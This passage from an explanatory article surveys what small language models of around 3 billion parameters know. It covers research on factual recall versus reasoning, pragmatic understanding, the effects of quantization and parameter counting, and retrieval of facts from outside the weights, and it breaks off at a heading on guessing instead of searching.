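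Li and the VibeThinker team also disagree about what GPQA Diamond tests. Li counts it as reasoning-heavy because scores have risen quickly at a fixed model size, while the VibeThinker team uses it to measure knowledge. Its questions require both knowledge and reasoning. A chemistry question may require the model to know how a class of compounds reacts and then apply that knowledge in several steps. Textbooks repeat such knowledge many times, so a small model can hold much of it.

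A second experiment gives better evidence that missing knowledge limits the score. Xu and colleagues had VibeThinker-3B write 32 solutions to each problem, list five key claims from each solution, and check those claims itself. They weighted each solution's vote on the final answer by the share of its claims that passed, raised to the fifth power, so one failed claim cuts the vote to about a third (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

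This procedure removed about half or more of the errors on four of the five mathematics tests and 18% on the fifth, IMO-AnswerBench. On GPQA Diamond it removed only 9%, raising the score from 70.2 to 72.9. Repeated attempts and checks help when the model can find the right answer some of the time. They help much less when it lacks a fact the answer depends on, though the IMO-AnswerBench result suggests that hard reasoning can also limit the gain.

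The paper includes no test of closed-book recall, so it does not show how many facts VibeThinker-3B knows or whether the reasoning training displaced any. The best evidence on displacement is that Llama 3.3 70B's score on Li's test hardly changed after DeepSeek trained it on R1's solutions. Similarly, the "Pro" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI aims at harder reasoning, score only about 1 point higher than the ordinary versions on that test. These models are all much larger than 3B, and a small model has less spare capacity, so the same training might make it lose more facts.

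### The cognitive core

If reasoning takes few parameters, a developer might build a small model that reasons well and knows very little. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, calls this a "cognitive core". He told Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills the model with knowledge, and it builds the internal machinery for recognizing patterns and solving problems. Karpathy wants to remove some of the knowledge and keep the machinery.

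Karpathy guesses that knowledge may hold models back, because they rely on what they remember and cope badly with situations unlike anything on the internet. VibeThinker-3B is not a test of this, because nobody removed any knowledge from it.

The other reason is that a model uses text in its prompt far better than text it saw in training. Patel calculated that Llama 3 70B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, can store only about 0.07 bits per training token. For each token in its prompt, the model keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data, roughly 35 million times as much. The same calculation for LFM3-1.7B, with 16-bit parameters and 22 trillion training tokens, gives about 0.001 bits per training token. Karpathy compares what a model stores in its parameters to a hazy memory of something read a year ago. If a small model's memory is that hazy, it makes sense to put documents in its prompt and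 keep its parameters for using them.

Goedecke also argues that a large model runs its calculations through all the parameters that store television plots and lists of kings, even when someone only wants to know which email in their inbox matters most. Looking up the occasional fact would take much less computation.

One objection is that a model needs knowledge to identify what it should look up. Suppose someone asks for a week of dinner menus for a parent who takes warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. A model that hasn't learned that vitamin K affects warfarin may treat this as an ordinary request for recipes and never search for how much vitamin K they contain.

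Knowledge also helps a model judge search results. Benjamin and Lawrence found an example while checking Li's questions. The School of Nursing at the University of Texas at Austin could date from 1890, when it opened in Galveston, from 1960, when Austin first offered nursing courses, or from 1976, when the school formally became part of the university in Austin. If a search returns all three dates, the model has to understand that a school can move between institutions and that a "founding year" can refer to different events in order to choose between them.

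Understanding the question can take knowledge too. An email saying that a supplier has filed for Chapter 11 seems urgent only to a reader who knows that Chapter 11 is a form of bankruptcy. The model could search for terms it doesn't know, but it would first have to recognize them as unfamiliar, and small models often guess instead.

These objections rule out a core with no knowledge. They are weaker against a 3B model that knows what most educated people know but lacks rarer facts. Knowing what Chapter 11 means is much more common than knowing when a minor college opened. Facts between these extremes are the difficult cases. Good 3B models miss most of Li's tier 3 facts, and could easily miss one like the warfarin fact.

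Goedecke objects that reasoning itself may depend on concrete knowledge. People learn a technique from examples and apply it more generally only after a lot of practice. If a model works the same way, removing the examples could remove the technique. Goedecke also cites research by Anthropic suggesting that large models form broader concepts than small ones. A small model may have an internal pattern for "dog", while a large one also has patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs such concepts, it may also need many parameters.

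VibeThinker-3B partly answers this objection, because its parameters are evidently enough for competition mathematics and short programs. It does not show that a model can learn to reason without first learning facts, because its base model had already trained on a large amount of ordinary text and code, and post-training built on what it had learned. Competition problems also state nearly everything the solver needs, while an email or a request for dinner menus often does not.

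### Separating memory from reasoning in the weights

To build a cognitive core by removing a model's knowledge, a developer would need to find where the model stores it. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this. The team, from the interpretability company Goodfire, looked for parts of a model's weights that matter for only a few texts.

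The method measures how much the model's prediction error changes when its weights shift slightly in a given direction. If the error rises steeply, the curvature in that direction is high. Averaged over many texts, the curvature is high in directions that many of them rely on. A memorized passage depends on directions that hardly matter to other texts, so the average curvature in those directions is low.

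Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens of text for OLMo-2 7B, an open model from Ai2. In the feed-forward parts of three late layers, they kept the directions that account for 60% of the total curvature and removed the rest. After the edit, the share of a set of memorized training passages that the model could recite word for word fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. They then measured how much of its original accuracy the edited model kept on other tasks.

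| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
| Closed-book factual questions | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3% to 16% |

Logical reasoning and reading were almost unaffected, while closed-book recall fell by 14% to 26%. This supports the idea that recall and some kinds of reasoning depend on partly different weights.

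Arithmetic fell even further than recall, which doesn't fit a simple division between reasoning and memory. In one example, the edited model reasoned through a word problem about sheep exactly as before and set up the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized some arithmetic, or may use specialized directions to calculate precisely. Either way, a developer who removed rarely used directions to save space would damage a skill that reasoning often needs.

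The edit also affected rare facts much more than common ones. Accuracy on which person runs a given company fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on the largest city in a country barely changed. Common facts therefore seem to share weights with general skills, or at least to be stored in directions that the edit kept. This makes a cognitive core harder to build from a 3B model, because most of the facts it knows are common ones, which this edit did not remove.

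*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced models' answers back to the pretraining documents that influenced them. For factual questions, those documents often stated the answer. For reasoning questions, they more often showed how to solve a similar problem, and one document could help with many questions of the same kind, as we would expect if models learn reusable procedures.

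*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes models pretrained on sequences generated by simple algorithms, which contain no facts. Particular kinds of sequence improved particular reasoning skills. The paper also cites an experiment in which a 1B model learned more per token from formal-language data than from ordinary text. Such data could help a small model learn procedures without using capacity to store names and dates, but a model trained only on it would not learn what the words in a user's question mean.

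Merullo and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually train smaller models that specialize in reasoning, but their experiment doesn't show that this would work. They removed directions from a finished 7B model, which had learned reasoning and facts together. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and the memorized text might return with further training.

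## Grammar and pragmatic understanding in small models

A 3B model writes nearly faultless English. It is much less reliable at inferring what people mean but don't say directly, although it handles common cases such as indirect requests well. Neither skill is a good predictor of how many facts the model holds.

### Inferring what a speaker means

If Ana asks Ben, "Are you coming tonight?" and he replies, "I have an exam tomorrow," she infers that he isn't coming. She assumes that his reply is relevant and knows that people usually study or sleep the night before an exam. Linguists call this kind of implied meaning an implicature. Pragmatic competence is the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

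Suppose Ana says of a colleague, "He's no Einstein." The literal meaning is too obvious to be worth saying, so the listener looks for another one. This inference also needs a fact, that Einstein is famous for his intelligence. Someone who has never heard of Einstein can tell that the comparison is unfavorable, but not in what respect.

Both exchanges require knowledge as well as inference, because even Ben's reply relies on knowing what exams are like. Exams and Einstein appear very often in a 3B model's training data. The model would probably struggle with "He's no Bobby Paterson", since few texts mention the bassist of Love and Money. If Ana is talking about a bass player, though, a model with good pragmatic skills could make up for the missing fact by guessing that Paterson plays well.

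Customs are harder to classify. *VakyArth* (2026), a test of pragmatic understanding in Indian languages, includes a Punjabi scene in which an aunt teases a latecomer by announcing that the VIP is here, so the program can start. All five models tested, including one with 31 billion parameters, took this as a warm welcome. An encyclopedia wouldn't list this way of teasing latecomers, but a model still has to learn it from text.

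### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) divides language ability into two parts. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, such as the rule that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" even though "bedroom" is singular. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

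World knowledge therefore belongs to functional competence, while pragmatics is partly formal and partly functional. If someone asks whether you know all these people and you answer "Some", you imply "not all" in almost any setting, which is close to a rule of the language. "I have an exam tomorrow" means "no" only as a reply to a question like Ana's, and understanding it takes social reasoning.

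The distinction comes from research on the human brain. People with severe aphasia lose nearly all their language, yet some can still play chess and do arithmetic. People with semantic dementia can still speak but may no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in an adult brain do not show that language and thought develop separately. A language model also learns both from the same text. For models, the distinction is mainly useful for classifying tests, because model size affects formal and functional scores differently.

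### Grammar needs little text and few parameters

Researchers usually test grammar with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one detail, only one of which is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, such as preferring "The truck has clearly tipped over" to "The truck has ever tipped over". On BLiMP, a large set of English minimal pairs, people score 89%. Mahowald and colleagues cite a model that scored 86% after training on at most 100 million words, roughly as much language as a child hears.

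*A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) found that a model with 410 million parameters reached about 80% accuracy after training on 1 billion tokens. More parameters and more text helped only a little, in both Chinese and English. Even models with billions of parameters were 20 to 30 points behind people in some areas, including pronouns and sentences with words left out. The paper suggests these may require understanding context as well as grammar. In Romanian, *BLiMP-RO* (2026) found that the accuracy of small models rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training text.

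Current 3B models train on thousands of times more text than these experiments used, so grammar no longer limits them. The TinyStories models, with fewer than 10 million parameters, wrote fluent stories.

### The first tests of implied meaning

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on 600 exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther asks Juan to a party on Friday and Juan says he has to work. The model processes the exchange twice, once ending "which means no" and once ending "which means yes", and passes if it assigns the correct version a higher probability. People averaged 86%. Without worked examples, base models scored between 51% and 61%, and guessing would give 50%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 58%.

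*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) tests seven kinds of pragmatic inference with multiple-choice questions. In one, Nate's wife points at a full garbage bag and asks, "Are you going out?" The options include the intended request, the literal question about his plans, and distractors that only share words with the story. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters did no better than chance. Flan-T5 XL, with 3 billion, beat chance on all seven kinds and outperformed another 3B model trained on a different set of instructions.

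Hu and colleagues also removed the stories and left only the remark and the question. Accuracy fell most for irony, since a remark like "It is so pleasant here" can be sincere or sarcastic depending on the scene. It fell much less for metaphor, which seems to draw more on general knowledge. Some jokes in the test also require general knowledge. In one, a woman on a diet asks for her pie to be cut into four pieces instead of eight, which is funny only to someone who knows that the amount of pie stays the same.

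### Results for models of about 3 billion parameters

The best recent evidence on small models comes from *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026), which reuses much of the material from both earlier tests and adds 60 questions based on sitcom dialogue in English and 60 in Chinese. In one English scene, a man with a stiff neck says that he relishes the thought of a stranger covering him with oil, and the model has to recognize that he hates the idea of a massage. The table shows English scores in percent, and the last column is the unweighted mean of all eleven tasks.

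| Model | Indirect requests and remarks | Irony | Jokes | Implied yes or no | Sitcom dialogue | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 20 | 50 | 23 | 28 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 65 | 49 | 25 | 53 | 33 | 47 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 67 | 51 | 30 | 70 | 31 | 47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88 | 51 | 23 | 63 | 33 | 51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80 | 49 | 45 | 75 | 41 | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 | 65 | 63 | 65 | 41 | 67 |
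| DeepSeek V4 Flash (284B) | 93 | 80 | 93 | 66 | 71 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (size undisclosed) | 97 | 97 | 100 | 86 | 87 | 93 |

Llama 3.2 3B interprets indirect remarks almost as well as a model more than 20 times its size. People hint at requests in a fairly small number of ways, so most of them probably appear in a small model's training data. Llama 3.2 3B recognizes only about half of the ironic remarks, and it scores close to chance on jokes. Native English speakers scored 77% on the sitcom questions, more than twice the score of any of the three 3B models. Each sitcom task has only 20 questions per language, so gaps of a few points between small models mean little.

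When small models fail, they mostly take the words literally. Literal readings account for about 69% of Llama 3.2 3B's classified errors on the English questions written specially for testing. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help, and its overall score went from 51% to 50%. Asking it to consider the speaker's intentions raised the score to 54%. Cao and colleagues had switched off or minimized built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so a small reasoning model might do better with it on.

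Llama 3.2 3B scored 37% on the Chinese versions of the indirect remarks, compared with 88% in English. Qwen3 4B, made by a Chinese developer, scored 73% in Chinese and 80% in English. Llama seems to rely heavily on conventions it learned from English text, because a general ability to infer intentions should carry over better between languages.

*Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) tested the simpler skill of telling a cooperative answer from an odd one. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers normally try to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary, and that listeners look for a hidden meaning when they aren't. Asked "How do you prefer your tea?", a cooperative speaker might say "With milk", and an uncooperative one "In a cup". OLMo-1B, with about 1 billion parameters, gave the cooperative answer a higher probability in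 79% of 2,250 exchanges. The best model trained on no more than 100 million tokens did so in 70%. Eight children aged about six or seven had averaged 86% on the 25 exchanges that inspired the test.

There is less evidence on how well small models handle reference. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to work out where an object is from words such as "here" and "there", whose meaning depends on who is speaking. *VakyArth* includes multiple-choice questions on such words in Hindi. An 8B Llama model scored 64% on them, and two models of about 32 billion parameters scored 71% and 79%. Neither paper clearly shows what a model under 4 billion parameters can do.

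### Instruction training and size

Post-training made a large difference in Ruis and colleagues' test. With five worked examples in the prompt, Cohere's 52-billion-parameter base model scored 65%, and the version trained to follow varied instructions scored 75%. The GPT-3 base models improved by only about 7 points from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters.

Base models have improved since then. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) repeated the test without worked examples. Alibaba's Qwen3 base models scored 64% with 0.6 billion parameters, 67% with 1.7 billion and 70% with 4 billion. Even the smallest beat GPT-3, which has nearly 300 times as many parameters. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the amount and quality of the pretraining text.

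The same study also includes a test with no answer options. In one example, a colleague asks, "Are you going to the gym?" and gets either a plain yes with a reason or the reply "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model explains what each speaker intends and why someone might choose that wording. GPT-4.1 judges which of two models' explanations is better. After full post-training, the 7B version of OLMo-2 beat its own base model in 89% of comparisons. A 70B Llama model won only 66% of its comparisons with one about a ninth of its size.

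In these comparisons, post-training mattered more than a large increase in size. Part of the 89% may reflect clearer writing, since base models are not trained to write explanations, although human raters largely agreed with GPT-4.1. The smallest model that Yu and colleagues followed through post-training has 7 billion parameters, so nobody has shown how the gains divide in a 3B model. Some benefits of prompting may also depend on model size. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) added summaries of theories such as Grice's to the prompt, and metaphor scores tended to improve only in models with at least 14 billion parameters.

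### Why fluency misleads

Mahowald and colleagues describe the common fallacy that anything good at language must also be good at thinking. This is a reasonable rule of thumb when judging people, because someone who speaks fluently about a subject has usually spent time learning about it. But it misled some people in the 1960s into attributing intelligence to Eliza, a very simple chat program.

Fluency is a poor guide to how much a language model knows, because nearly all current models are fluent. Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-5.5 both write correct English, though GPT-5.5 recalls far more facts. Tactful conversation is a slightly better guide, because a model needs much of the common knowledge behind everyday talk to understand Ben's excuse or Ana's remark about Einstein. But a good 3B model already has most of that knowledge, and an hour of pleasant conversation may never involve the rarer facts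 it lacks.

Post-training widens the gap between a small model's fluency and its factual knowledge, because it improves conversation much more than recall. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT learned its confident style but were weaker on facts, and that crowd workers without expertise often preferred answers that merely sounded right. Distillation can likewise give a 3B model the style of a model with far more factual knowledge.

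A small model's wording also does not reliably show how sure it should be. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gave Qwen3 4B 300 prompts in which the information supplied made an answer possible but not certain, and the model stated the answer as a fact in 33 of them. It also answered correctly on all 150 prompts where the information did settle the answer, so a reader would see the same flat statement in those 33 cases as in the justified ones.

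People are poor at catching such errors on subjects they don't know. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw an AI system's answers without explanations or sources agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. The researchers warn that this preference for wrong answers probably arose because they deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot study. Obscure facts are also hard, and few people who ask a 3B model when Hunan Normal University opened would notice a wrong year.

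## What a parameter count leaves out

It is hard to tell how many facts a small model holds by talking to it. Its parameter count is a better guide, but developers count parameters in different ways and store them at different precisions, so a label such as "3B" can mean several things. Models with the same count can also recall quite different numbers of facts.

### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model has a total parameter count, which includes every expert, and an active count, which includes only the parameters that process a given token. Across 41 such models, Li found that total parameters explain 67% of the variation in factual scores and active parameters explain 41%.

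Three of Alibaba's models each have about 3 billion active parameters but differ in total size. Qwen3 30B-A3B, with 30 billion parameters in total, scores 44.8% on Li's test, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B scores 54.8%, and Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B scores 56.4%. Llama 3.2 3B, a dense model that does about as much computation per token, scores 31.8%. Li's line gives 48%, 49% and 54% for the three total sizes and 32% for a 3B model, so the Qwen models' scores are much closer to the values for their total sizes.

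In a mixture-of-experts model, different tokens use different experts, so an expert that is idle for one token may hold a fact that the model needs for the next. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with invented biographies by splitting the feed-forward layers into 32 experts. Each token then used only 8.8% of the parameters, but the models stored just 1.3 times less than dense models of the same total size. The facts must therefore be spread fairly evenly across the experts.

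At 2 bits per parameter, a mixture-of-experts model with 7.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active, could hold about 12 billion bits, even after the 1.3-fold loss. A dense 1.3B model could hold 2.6 billion. Li's line gives 38% for a 7.9B model and 26% for a 1.3B one. The mixture-of-experts model also needs the memory of a 7.9B model, since any expert may be used for the next token, but its computation per token is similar to that of a 1.3B model.

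Total parameter count predicts scores less well for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones, where it explains 88% of the variation. Tencent's Hunyuan A13B has 80 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and scores 33%, about the same as a dense 4B model. Refusals explain only part of this low score, because the model answers about half of the tier 3 questions wrong.

### Effective parameters

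Google labels some of its small models with an "effective" size that is smaller than their total parameter count. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* reports that Gemma 3n E2B normally loads over 5 billion parameters but can run with 1.91 billion in memory. *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) lists the larger E4B at 8 billion parameters in total, with about 4 billion in its core. E2B can run in as little as 2 gigabytes of memory, and E4B in as little as 3. The newer Gemma 4 E4B has 4.5 billion effective parameters and 8 billion with its embeddings (Raschka, *per layer embeddings*).

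Some of the missing parameters process images and sound, and a program that handles only text can skip them. Most of the others are per-layer embeddings, which give the model more numbers for each token at every layer, whereas the model reads an ordinary embedding table once, before the first layer. The model needs only the rows for the tokens it is processing, so a phone can keep these tables in ordinary storage or process them on its main processor, leaving the graphics chip's scarce, fast memory for the core.

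Parameters outside fast memory could in principle hold facts. In Li's test, Gemma 3n E4B scores 34.8%, where the line predicts 34% for 4 billion parameters and 39% for 8 billion. Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary dense model, scores 33.0%. The extra parameters therefore seem to add little recall, which fits the earlier evidence that lookup tables store fewer facts per parameter than a dense model's layers. But this is only one model, and the 4-point gap between its score and the 8-billion prediction is well within the usual scatter.

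For factual recall, then, it makes sense to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, but only the effective parameters of Gemma 3n.

### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits without changing the parameter count. Allen-Zhu and Li's models lost no capacity at 8 bits, even when they were already full, but at 4 bits their capacity fell from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. At those rates, a 3B model that could hold 120 million facts of 50 bits each would hold 42 million at 4 bits.

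Ordinary models seem to lose much less at 4 bits. In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał tested 55 quantized versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B on Li's questions. Versions at 5 bits or more matched the original. Scores dropped among the 3-bit versions and fell more steeply at 2 bits. The models lost the most obscure facts first. Migdał thinks a good 4-bit version is probably fine and an 8-bit version is safe.

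The gap between these results probably has two causes. Allen-Zhu and Li's models were filled with facts, while a working model probably has some unused capacity. The quantized files that people download also mix precisions, storing sensitive parts such as the embedding table at more bits than the labeled number. Migdał's threshold of 20 gigabytes for "5-bit" versions equals almost 6 bits per parameter.

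The same model's other abilities held up better. In earlier tests, Migdał asked quantized versions to write code that draws a pelican on a bicycle. Quantization to 4 bits or more did not affect the drawings, and at 3 bits the difference was visible only when averaged over many samples. Benchmark scores also changed surprisingly little. Judging a 3-bit version by its drawings would therefore miss its loss of facts.

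Migdał also measured how far each version's token probabilities had drifted from the original's. This drift had a correlation of −0.98 with the factual score. Migdał suggests that light rounding removes only noise, but that heavier rounding damages the model faster than shrinking it would, because a smaller model is still trained to make the best use of its parameters, while rounding ignores the training data.

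### Why small models have less margin

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights, may harm a 27B model less than a 3B one. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 quantized models with 0.35 billion to 14 billion parameters on 429 rare English words. The models had to use each word in sentences and, separately, define it. At a common 4-bit setting, every model with at least 1 billion parameters kept its ability to define the words.

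When quantized to about 2.6 bits per weight, models under 2 billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of the definitions they had given correctly before. Most models above about 3 billion lost few, though one with 3.8 billion lost many. Within the Qwen2.5 family, which uses the same vocabulary at every size, the 1.5B model lost 67% and the 7B model 4%.

The damage is hard to notice because the models still use words they can no longer define. IBM's Granite 4.0 H 1B correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song at 16 bits. At 2.6 bits it replied that "dirge" is not an official English word, yet used it in a fluent sentence about tourists who take "a dirge through Europe".

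Developers often check a quantized model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Singh and colleagues found that this can be misleading. Perplexity rose by 45% in one 2.6-bit model and by 48% in another, but the first lost 4% of its definitions and the second 44%. Results also differed between files that two providers had made from the same model, so a test of one file may not apply to another.

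Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, found a similar mismatch when they rounded the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it runs, rather than its parameters. In four models of between 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, including Llama 3.2 3B, the best 4-bit settings raised perplexity by 6% to 16% and lowered closed-book accuracy by 10% to 23%. A model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the other three knew as one that they all knew. Random noise of the same size removed the same kinds of fact, so rare facts seem fragile in general.

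However, Singh and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which compressing three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters removed a larger share of their original accuracy on questions about popular entities than on questions about rare ones. Perhaps the models knew few of the rare answers to begin with and could still guess some correctly after compression.

Quantization also degrades recall of memorized passages more than general skills. In *Bits and Memories* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters kept about 95% of its capability at 4 bits but could recite only a little over 70% of the text it had memorized.

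Pruning, which removes parameters, does more harm than quantization, which rounds them. Removing three-quarters of a model's 16-bit parameters leaves as many bits as storing them all at 4 bits. Singh and colleagues cite a comparison by Zhou and colleagues of six models with 0.5 billion to 3.8 billion parameters. Quantizing to 4 bits lowered accuracy by at most 5.6%, while pruning 75% of the parameters lowered it by up to 48%.

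### A comparison at equal file size

A phone or laptop limits a model's file size more than its parameter count. A 6-gigabyte file can hold a 3B model at 16 bits, a 6B model at 8 bits or a 12B model at 4 bits. The table compares the three models using Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity at each precision, and again using Li's line, which ignores any loss from rounding.

| Contents of a 6-gigabyte file | Capacity for facts | Score on Li's line |
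|---|---|---|
| 3B model at 16 bits | 6 billion bits | 32% |
| 6B model at 8 bits | 12 billion bits | 37% |
| 12B model at 4 bits | 8.4 billion bits | 41% |

The 3B model at 16 bits comes last on both measures. Real 12B models also outscore a real 3B model at full precision. Gemma 3 12B scores 40% and Mistral Nemo 12B scores 43%, and they answer 48% and 56% of tier 3 questions, compared with 31% for Llama 3.2 3B. Rounding to 4 bits would have to lower a 12B model's score by about 9 points to erase its lead, and Migdał's results suggest a much smaller loss.

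The choice between the 6B model at 8 bits and the 12B model at 4 bits is less clear. In Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, a model filled to capacity with facts loses nearly two-thirds of them at 4 bits, which favors the 6B model. Most models in use are probably not that full, so the 12B model is likely to recall more, though it does about twice as much computation per token.

Reducing precision to fit more parameters stops helping somewhere below 4 bits. A 1.5-gigabyte file can hold a 3B model at 4 bits or a 4.6B model at 2.6 bits. The larger model would gain only about 3 points on Li's line, and rounding its weights to 2.6 bits could easily lower its score by more than that.

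At 8 bits per parameter, a 3B model takes up 3 gigabytes and should hold just as much factual knowledge as it does at 16 bits, so there is little reason to run it at 16.

### Models of the same size

Even when parameters are counted the same way and have the same precision, models of the same size can differ in how much they know. Li's line estimates a model's size from its score to within a factor of 2 for 72% of models and a factor of 3 for 86%. The 90% interval is a factor of 3.2 either way, so a model that scores like a 3B one could have anywhere from 0.9 billion to 9.6 billion parameters.

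Few of these differences come from the choice of questions. With about 1,300 questions, chance shifts a small model's score by roughly 1.5 points either way, which changes its estimated size by about a quarter. The table gives the sizes of several small models estimated from Li's line, and how often each answered tier 5 questions wrongly rather than correctly or declining to answer.

| Model | Actual parameters | Score | Scores like | Wrong answers on tier 5 |
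|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 billion | 36.5% | 6 billion | 80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 33.0% | 4 billion | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 31.8% | 3 billion | 3% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 30.1% | 2 billion | 94% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 28.9% | 2 billion | 57% |

Ministral 3B scores 4.7 points higher than Llama 3.2 3B, but about half of that lead comes from tiers 5 to 7, where small models earn points mostly by lucky guessing. If Ministral matched Llama on those tiers, it would score 34% overall, which is typical of a model with about 4 billion parameters.

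Refusals may explain part of the remaining gap between Llama and Ministral. Llama declines nearly half of the tier 3 questions, while Ministral attempts almost all of them. Llama would match Ministral's 40% on that tier if it attempted the questions it declined and got about one in five of them right. Nobody has tested whether it could, so Ministral may still hold somewhat more factual knowledge.

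Larger models show how much refusals can distort the score. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scores 77.3% with thinking, like a model with 2.2 trillion parameters, but only 60.1% without it, like one with 181 billion. Without thinking, it declines about 64% of tier 5 questions. Some of the gap may come from thinking helping the model recall facts, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model had the fact.

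Post-training affects recall as well as willingness to answer. Nvidia made Nemotron Super 49B by removing parts of Llama 3.3 70B and training it further. Nemotron scores 46.1%, compared with 56.8% for the original, a drop about four times as large as Li's line predicts for the smaller size. Pruning and later training both contributed, but the scores don't show how much each did. Llama 3.2 3B was also pruned from a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and it scores about what its size predicts. A pruned model can therefore have normal recall for its new size if it gets enough training afterward.

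Training data probably accounts for much of what remains, though developers publish too little about it to show how much. Phi-3-mini's low score is consistent with its training on textbook-style text. Adjusting for the developer isn't reliable either, because Qwen3.5 0.8B scores like a model a third of its size, while Qwen3.5 9B, tested with thinking, scores like one twice its size.

The overall score also doesn't show which subjects a model knows. The 140 models in Li's study recognized 44% of researchers in programming languages but only 18% of those in computer architecture, although the two groups had similar average citation counts. Migdał points out that a Python programmer may not care whether a model knows the Strait of Messina, but will care whether it knows the many small quirks of Python packages, most of which it can't work out. A 3B model trained mainly on code could suit that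 programmer better than Llama 3.2 3B and still score lower on Li's test.

The table sets out how far a parameter count can be trusted for each purpose, and what else to check.

| Property | How well the count predicts it | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Long-tail recall | Well, to within about a factor of 3 in size, using total parameters for mixture-of-experts models | Refusals, training text, and precision below 4 bits |
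| Memory for the parameters | Almost exactly: parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 | Whether the software keeps per-layer embeddings outside fast memory |
| Reasoning | Weakly: size explains 52% of the variation on GPQA Diamond | Post-training and release date |
| Refusal behavior | Not at all: wrong answers on tier 5 range from 3% to 80% between two 3B models | Post-training, and a test that counts refusals separately |
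| Fit to a subject | Not at all | A test on questions from that subject |

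## Supplying facts from outside the weights

A model can answer with a fact that its parameters don't hold if a program finds the fact and adds it to the prompt. Some makers of small models expect developers to work this way. Apple's *Meet the Foundation Models framework* (2025), a talk for app developers, introduces the language model that runs on the company's phones and computers. The model has 3 billion parameters at 2 bits each, and the speaker says it is "not designed for world knowledge or advanced reasoning". Apple optimized it for tasks such as summarizing, extracting details and classifying.

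At that precision, the weights contain at most 6 billion bits in total. The middle estimate of 120 million facts for a 3B model would use all of them, leaving none for grammar, so this model must hold far fewer. Apple's *A Summary of the WWDC25 Group Lab* (2025) suggests using a larger server model for tasks that need world knowledge, and otherwise passing the small model the data it needs. The small model can read only about 4,000 tokens at a time, or roughly 3,000 English words. Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) describes a new built-in semantic search, which finds text by meaning.

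### The steps of a lookup

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose someone asks a phone assistant when Hunan Normal University opened. The app's instructions describe a search tool, and the model writes a query such as "Hunan Normal University founded". A separate program ranks passages by the words they share with the query, or by how close they are to it in meaning, and adds the best ones to the prompt. The model reads them and either answers "1938" or searches again. Some systems search for every question instead of letting the model decide.

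Even when a small model can search for facts, it may answer without searching, write a poor query, miss the answer in the text, or rely on a passage that is wrong or about something else.

### Guessing instead of searching

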